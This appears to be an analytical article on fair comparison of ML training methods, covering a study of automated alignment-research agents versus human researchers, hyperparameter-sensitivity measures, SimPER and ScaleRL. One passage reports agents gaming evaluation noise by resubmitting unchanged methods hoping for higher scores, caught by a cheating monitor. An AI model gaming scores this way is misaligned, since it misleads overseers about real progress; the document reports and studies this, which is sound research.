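| Sycophancy | 4 | 221 | 12% | 26% |
| Prompt injection | 3 | 151 | at least 2% | 79% |
| Reward hacking | 5 | 44 | 0% | 96% |
| Social bias | 4 | 170 | 0% | 60% |

The capability check rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or instruction following. The geometric mean is zero if even one benchmark fails to improve, so an idea that scored 0% may still have had an effect. An agent that saw a score of 0% could fix the weak point on its next attempt, but a human researcher could not.

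The agents won on all seven failures with about 35 times as many attempts in total. If all the attempts at a failure were independent draws of equal average quality, the agents would still have a 96% chance (163/169) of winning on deception and a 77% chance of winning on all seven. Winning every time is therefore weak evidence that the agents had better ideas. The size of some leads is stronger evidence that their final methods worked better.

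Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, and they warn that taking the best of about 150 noisy scores biases the agents' result upwards. The bias is probably modest. Suppose a method raises four benchmarks of 200 questions each from 50% to 75%. The combined score then has a standard error of about 3 percentage points of the gap, and the highest-scoring of 150 equally good methods would look about 8 points better than it is. A bias of that size could explain much of the 14-point lead on sycophancy, but not the 57-point lead on jailbreaks.

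Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, a summary for the public, makes the difference look larger. It reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%. These figures appear to match a chart in the paper that compares the agents' best method, averaged over runs, with the average human idea. Comparing the best result on each side reduces the lead from 65 points to at most 31.

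The two best methods for reducing deception also shared an approach. Both trained the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure, using its own honest answers as targets. The human proposal described its learning rate and other settings as starting values to tune, but its author never got to tune them. In another experiment, which came closer to an equal search, Chen and colleagues gave agents a human idea as a starting point in 30 runs and let them choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups reached similar scores, which suggests that repeated testing mattered more than where the first idea came from. But the agents were free to abandon the human idea, so this was not a pure test of its quality.

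The agents had the smaller budget in dollars. Five agents working for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost $960, excluding the graphics processors, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200. The large number of attempts is part of what makes agents attractive to an organisation deciding how to spend its money. It is a problem only for the claim that agents have better ideas than people.

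### Which scores came from held-out tests?

The comparison with human ideas used the same benchmarks on which the agents had spent up to two days trying to improve their scores. The agents never saw the test questions, but they saw the scores, so those benchmarks served as validation data.

Other tests give better evidence that the agents' methods work at all. The top method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never optimised. The team used this benchmark to choose among the leading methods, then tested the chosen ones with Petri. In Petri, one model invents difficult conversations and rates another's worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The chosen methods were safer than the untrained model on almost every failure and conversation length. These tests did not include the human ideas, so they cannot show whether the agents' lead would hold on new data.

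The Petri results also suggest that the later part of the search achieved little. For two failures, Chen and colleagues tested methods from different positions in the agents' ranking. Lower scores are safer:

| Model tested | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

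A mid-ranked method scored much lower on the benchmarks than the winner but was about as safe. The team notes that four methods per failure are too few to tell whether the gains level off. The small models may also have had little room left to improve.

Optimising a single benchmark carried a greater risk. One group of agents worked only on a prompt-injection benchmark and closed 70.9% of its gap. The same method closed 2.0% of the gap on one related benchmark and −11.9% on another, where it made the model worse. It closed 69.4% on the benchmark that the main study held out for prompt injection, so a team that relied on that test alone would have missed the problem.

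Some agents also tried to benefit from noise in the scores. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of those cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. One of these resubmissions reached the top three in its ranking. Chen and colleagues excluded all the flagged methods from their reported results.

Benchmarks made this kind of check possible. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that on tasks without a reliable measure, optimisation would shift an agent's mistakes towards those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. More attempts could then produce a result that is more convincing but no better.

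Chen and colleagues measured gains over the untrained model, but their main comparison does not include the same model with a carefully written prompt, which might achieve similar gains with less effort. The human proposal for deception cites an experiment in which an instruction to be honest raised scores by 9 to 12 points. For power seeking, 95% of the agents' methods used preference optimisation, mostly DPO, so an ordinary DPO sweep with the same number of runs would help to separate the effect of the agents' inventions from the benefit of tuning a known method.

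## What should a fair comparison report?

Researchers can compare methods by running each with its default settings, giving each the same number of tuning trials or the same compute, or tuning each until its score stops improving. Each approach is fair in its own way but tests something different, so a paper needs to report which one it used.

### Four rules, three winners

In this invented example, the scores are expected results on new test data, so luck in the selection plays no part.

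| Method | GPU-hours per run | Default settings | Best of 5 trials | Best of 20 trials | Best of 100 trials, no further gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 60 | 61 | 62 | 62 |
| B | 10 | 54 | 59 | 63 | 66 |
| C | 40 | 57 | 60 | 65 | 65 |

| Rule | Question it answers | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings | What does a user get at once? | A, with 60 |
| 20 trials each | What does a fixed number of attempts achieve? | C, with 65 |
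| 200 GPU-hours each | What can a group with this budget expect? | B, with 63 |
| Tuning until gains stop | What can the method reach? | B, with 66 |

With five trials each instead of 20, A would win, so the size of the budget matters as well as the rule.

Default settings suit a user who doesn't intend to tune anything, but they can still favour a new method. If the inventors of a new loss chose its default on the benchmarks they report, theyha​ve tuned the new loss on those benchmarks but not the baseline. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) largely avoids this problem in some of its tests. It proposes DPPO, which limits each update by a measure of divergence instead of PPO's probability ratio. In those tests, the researchers ran both versions with a training library's standard settings and changed only how they limited updates. The settings came from earlier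 work, so they are unlikely to favour DPPO. But the results don't show how well the version with PPO's ratio would do with better settings.

Giving each method the same number of tuning trials doesn't account for differences in compute per run, and the comparison can still be unfair if the search range suits only one method. Matching total compute accounts for those differences, but the result then depends partly on how efficiently each method's code runs.

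Tuning until gains stop takes the most compute of these rules, and it is hard to know when to stop. *LLMZero* (2026) presents an AI agent that adjusts several GRPO settings during a run in response to how training is going. On four tasks, the agent outperformed grid search by 6% to 15% in relative terms. Grid search with fixed settings may therefore stop finding gains even when changing the settings during a run would improve results further.

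### Which settings should each method tune?

Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, part of a guide to tuning, divides hyperparameters into three groups according to an experiment's purpose. Scientific hyperparameters are those whose effect the researcher wants to measure. Nuisance hyperparameters need tuning separately for each value of the scientific ones for the comparison to be fair. Fixed hyperparameters stay the same throughout, so the conclusions may not hold for other values.

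Here is how a group might apply this to a comparison of DPO with a new loss that has its own β and a target margin:

| Setting | Group | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The loss itself | Scientific | The paper makes a claim about it. |
| Learning rate | Nuisance | Its best value may differ between the losses. |
| β | Nuisance, with a separate range for each loss | The two values of β scale different quantities. |
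| Target margin | Nuisance, new loss only | DPO has no such setting. |
| Number of epochs | Nuisance if the group can afford it | One loss may overfit sooner. |
| Batch size, starting model, data | Fixed | The conclusion applies only to these choices. |

Google calls a setting conditional if it exists only for some values of the scientific hyperparameter, and warns against treating two conditional settings as the same because they share a name. In its example, the best learning rate ranges for two optimisers typically differ by several orders of magnitude. Li's table of settings shows the same problem with β, which is 0.1 for both DPO and SimPO.

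With the same number of trials, a loss with more nuisance hyperparameters can be tested at fewer values of each. A grid of about 20 configurations allows four or five values per hyperparameter when there are two, but fewer than three when there are three. If the comparison is meant to show what a user can achieve in 20 trials, this is a real disadvantage of the more complicated loss, and the comparison should not correct for it.

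A group that can't tune everything has to fix some nuisance settings. The guide recommends fixing those that interact least with the scientific settings, but researchers don't always know which these are. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) examined algorithms for simulated control tasks and Atari games. The learning rate had the most influence for every algorithm on Atari, but on the control tasks, tuning only the learning rate and a few standard settings could miss the main source of variation for several algorithms.

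The guide also separates two kinds of random variation. Trial variance is the variation between runs with the same settings and different seeds. Study variance is the variation between whole searches, since a second search might select another configuration. Retraining the selected configuration with five seeds measures only trial variance. A group can estimate study variance without a second search by resampling the trials it has already run, as researchers do for curves of expected validation performance.

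Google's guide recommends usually judging each trial by the best validation score it reached during training. This helps a method whose score fluctuates between checkpoints more than a steady one. Google wrote the guide for people improving a deployed model, who can accept a change without being certain that it helps. A paper claiming that one method beats another needs to test the selected checkpoint on new data.

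### Measuring how much a method relies on tuning

Two methods can have the same tuned score even though one needs new settings for every task and the other doesn't. Adkins, Bowling and White, in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, presented at NeurIPS in 2024, proposed a number for this difference. They rescaled scores on each task so that the 5th percentile of all results became 0 and the 95th became 1. For a method with rescaled score Γ(e, h) on task e with settings h, the sensitivity is

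$$\Phi=\underbrace{\mathrm{mean}_e\,\max_h\,\Gamma(e,h)}_{\text{tuned for each task}}\;-\;\underbrace{\max_h\,\mathrm{mean}_e\,\Gamma(e,h)}_{\text{one setting for all tasks}}$$

Suppose a method has three configurations. The first scores 1.0 on task X and 0.4 on task Y, the second scores 0.5 and 0.9, and the third scores 0.8 on both. Choosing the best configuration separately for each task gives an average of 0.95. The best single configuration is the third, which averages 0.8, so the sensitivity is the difference, 0.15.

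Adkins and colleagues applied the measure to plain PPO and six variants on five simulated robots. Three variants rescaled the advantages, two rescaled the policy's observations, and one compressed the value function's targets. For each algorithm, they tried five values of each of four hyperparameters and ran each of the 625 configurations 200 times on every robot. The more than 4.3 million runs took about 4.5 GPU-years, or roughly half a minute each.

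No variant both raised the tuned score and lowered the sensitivity. All three ways of rescaling advantages raised both, and for two of them sensitivity rose by more than the tuned score. Sensitivity (Φ) is the tuned score minus the score with one setting for all tasks, so the single-setting score must have fallen for these two variants. A researcher who tuned them for each robot would have reported an improvement over PPO, but a user with one configuration for all five robots would have done better with plain PPO. Adkins and colleagues concluded that some reported improvements may come from greater reliance on tuning.

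The measure depends on the choice of tasks, and adding easy tasks on which every configuration does well can make a method look less sensitive. It also doesn't measure how hard good settings are to find. Φ is zero even if a method works only in one narrow range, as long as that range is the same on every task.

Noise can create sensitivity where there is none, because picking the best configuration separately for each task gives luck more chances. If n configurations are equally good and each score has an independent error with standard deviation s, the apparent sensitivity over E tasks is on average

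$$e_n\,s\left(1-\frac{1}{\sqrt{E}}\right)$$

where e_n is the expected maximum of n standard normal values. With 20 configurations, five tasks and an error of 2 points, this comes to about 2 points. The robot study averaged up to 200 runs per configuration, which makes the effect small, but a study with one seed could mistake it for a real result.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published this measure for a method of training language models. It is needed because DPO's best β differed widely between instruction following and maths in experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues. A modest version with two losses, 15 configurations, five tasks and three seeds would take 450 runs, or 18,000 GPU-hours at 40 GPU-hours per run. With a model as small as the one in Li's comparison of 20 losses, it would take only about 135 GPU-hours.

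### Does a loss without hyperparameters solve the problem?

Another response is to remove the settings. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *SimPER*, proposed a loss with no β, no target margin and no reference model:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{SimPER}}=-e^{a(y_w)}+e^{a(y_l)}$$

As in SimPO, a(y) is the average log-probability per token, so each exponential is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. Training raises this mean for the preferred response and lowers it for the rejected one. The gradient of each exponential is the exponential times the gradient of a(y), so a rejected response that is already improbable has little effect on the update.

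The title calls the method an approach "without hyperparameters", but the appendix shows that this applies only to the loss. The team searched four learning rates, from 3×10⁻⁷ to 1×10⁻⁶, for every method. They took the batch size of 128, the single epoch and the learning-rate schedule from SimPO. These are the searches they describe for some of the methods:

| Method | Values tried in the loss | Learning rates | Configurations |
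|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3 for β | 4 | 12 |
| SLiC | 4 for each of 2 settings | 4 | 64 |
| SimPO | 2 for β, 6 for γ | 4 | 48 |
| SimPER | None | 4 | 4 |

On AlpacaEval 2, SimPER's length-controlled win rates were 0.9 to 5.7 points higher than SimPO's on the four Mistral and Llama models. Winning with a twelfth as many configurations as SimPO would be good evidence that SimPER is better, because if the two methods were equally good, SimPER would win only about 8% of the time on each model.

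However, Xiao and colleagues probably did not run new searches for those baselines. They say they tuned every baseline thoroughly, but all eight of their length-controlled scores for DPO and SimPO are identical to those in the original SimPO paper. They most likely reused that paper's scores or models. If so, DPO's score also reflects that paper's narrow range of β.

Removing a hyperparameter from a formula also doesn't make the result insensitive to it. SimPER in effect fixes β at 1, since it could have used exp(βa), where a is the mean log probability of a response's tokens, and tuned β. With β = 1, a response whose tokens have a geometric mean probability of 0.5 gets five times the weight of one at 0.1, and with β = 2 it would get 25 times the weight. SimPER's tables don't show whether 1 is a good choice for other models and tasks, and ASFT's large gain from an added β suggests that it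 may not be.

SimPER is also a pointwise loss, and pointwise losses mostly did worse when Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned each loss separately. That makes SimPER a good candidate for the same test. Tuning it takes less compute, since four runs cover its published learning-rate range, but so far the evidence that it beats a well-tuned DPO is weak.

### Separating speed from the ceiling

A comparison at one amount of training can mistake a fast learner for a better method. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried to separate the two by fitting a curve to each run. Their tests used problems with checkable answers, mainly in maths. If R₀ is the starting pass rate and C is the compute used so far, the curve is

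$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. The last three columns below show the share of the total gain that the fitted curves imply for three versions of the same recipe on an 8-billion-parameter model.

| Version | Ceiling A | C_mid, GPU-hours | B | Gain by 5,000 GPU-hours | Gain by 20,000 | Gain by 100,000 |
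|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size 768 | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 | 79% | 98% | over 99% |
| Batch size 2,048 | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 21% | 74% | 98% |
| Longer responses, up to about 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 | 18% | 75% | 98% |

A search that stopped every run at 5,000 GPU-hours would reject both of the versions with the higher ceiling.

The recipe, ScaleRL, combines existing techniques that did well in separate tests. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, including one run of 100,000. For that run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it predicted the rest closely. When they removed one component of ScaleRL at a time, the ceilings stayed within the error margin of 0.02, estimated from three repeated runs, and most components affected only the speed.

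Tuning can also change the ceiling, A. With DAPO, raising the upper clip limit first raised A and then lowered it. The clip range had hardly mattered in Gan and colleagues' web-agent experiments, but ScaleRL's starting point reused older samples for several updates, which makes clipping matter more. For GSPO, which clips the probability ratio of a whole response, the published setting of around 10⁻⁴ did not work well. Values of 4×10⁻³ and above did, and small changes among those made little difference. A researcher who had relied on the published default would have underrated GSPO.

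The comparison between ScaleRL and rival recipes also has gaps. Khatri and colleagues developed ScaleRL through many tests on the same model and data, but they mostly ran just one adapted configuration of each rival. They did adjust DAPO's clip limit and gave it a larger batch. All the reinforcement learning runs they describe use a constant learning rate of 5×10⁻⁷, and the learning rate isn't among the design choices they tested. In Google's terms, it should normally count as a nuisance hyperparameter, not a fixed one.

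The curve also has limits. The fits start after about 1,500 GPU-hours, which is more compute than 37 runs of 40 GPU-hours each. They predict scores on held-out problems from the training dataset, not performance on other tasks. The predicted ceiling also depends on the formula. A power law fitted to the first half of the longest run put the ceiling, A, at 1.0, although the run levelled off near 0.65.

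*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that most groups stop training long before any plateau appears. It tests a simpler law in which the score rises with the logarithm of compute, without a ceiling. This law and the one with a ceiling both fitted the observed scores very well, so a good fit to a short run is not evidence of a ceiling. Extrapolation was reliable up to about twice the compute in maths, but less reliable in coding and planning.

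### A minimum report for a preference-training paper

The following table lists what a reader needs to judge a comparison, with entries from an invented paper that compares DPO with a new loss.

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | 15 random trials for each loss |
| Search ranges | Learning rate from 1×10⁻⁷ to 5×10⁻⁶ for both; β from 0.001 to 0.3 for DPO and from 0.1 to 30 for the new loss; no winning value near an edge |
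| Number of trials | 15 for DPO, 15 for the new loss and 5 for SFT, plus 12 earlier runs while developing the new loss |
| Selection data | 500 separate prompts scored by a reward model; AlpacaEval 2 used once, after selection |
| Seeds | Five for the winning configuration of each loss, with every score listed |
| Failed runs | 2 of 15 for DPO and 4 of 15 for the new loss, all counted as trials |
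| Total compute | 56 runs, about 2,200 GPU-hours, plus evaluation |
| Check of the baseline code | One DPO run in a second, independent framework, within half a point of the first |
| Simplest alternatives | SFT on the preferred responses, and best-of-16 from the starting model |

Counting the 12 development runs, the search was less equal than the rule suggests. If the two losses were equally good and all the trials were comparable, the new loss would have a 64% chance of producing the best score, because it had 27 of the 42 trials.

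A fair comparison should report failed runs, because leaving them out makes an unstable method look better than it is. Adkins and colleagues excluded any configuration that diverged in more than 10% of its runs and averaged the others over only the runs that didn't diverge. They disclosed this, but someone using the method would still have to deal with the failures. A high failure rate can also be a sign of a poorly chosen search range or, as Google notes, a bug.

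The selection data need to resemble the final test and also distinguish between configurations. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) treats whether a metric can distinguish between them as a separate question for every metric. A judge that favours long answers may select the configuration that produces the longest ones. Publishing the score of every trial also helps readers see how quickly performance falls away from the best values. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cautions that a curve of performance against hyperparameter values needs enough runs at each value and can still miss the best performance if it lies between two tested values.

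Researchers should check the baseline with independent code. Matching a published score is weaker evidence that the baseline is correct, because both results may come from the same faulty software, as happened with the SFT baselines in papers on mixed-policy training.

### Would this shut out small groups?

Most items in the table need only a log of runs that the group has already made. The baseline search, extra seeds, SFT runs and code check are expensive, so stricter standards could favour rich laboratories. In the invented paper, these four items add 28 runs to the 28 that the group would have needed for its own trials and one run of DPO. At 40 GPU-hours per run and $3 per GPU-hour, the extra runs cost about $3,400 and keep an eight-GPU machine busy for six days. This doubles the training bill, which is a serious burden for some groups, but the delay is short compared with the time others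 may lose building on a false result.

The objection is much stronger for large-scale reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues used 16,000 GPU-hours for each test of a single component, and no small group could repeat that for several baselines. Requiring it would leave such comparisons to a few companies.

Small groups have several cheaper options:

- **Fewer baselines.** Running eight baselines twice each takes about as much compute as tuning one of them with 16 trials. The tuned baseline usually gives better evidence.
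- **A smaller model.** A full search may cost little at 1.5 billion parameters, as long as the paper limits its claim to that size.
- **More trials for the baseline.** With 20 runs, a group could give 15 to the baseline and five to its own method. If the methods were equally good, its own would win only 25% of the time, so a win means more. The drawback is that five trials may not find good settings for a method that really is better.
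- **Warning signs during training.** *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026), a study of models with up to 7 billion parameters on a single machine, recommends tracking measures such as the spread of rewards, the KL divergence and the share of responses cut off at the length limit. If rewards barely vary, for example, a higher sampling temperature may help. Khatri and colleagues found that runs with a batch size of 768 typically became unstable when 10% to 15% of responses were cut off. These checks can expose a failing baseline without a sweep, although a run that looks healthy may still have poor settings.

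A group that lacks the resources for any of these can still publish a comparison at default settings and say that it used them. Reviewers would need to accept a narrower claim instead of asking for more baselines. Comparisons at small budgets favour methods that learn quickly, so losing at 5,000 GPU-hours is not a good reason to abandon a method that someone else could train for 100,000.
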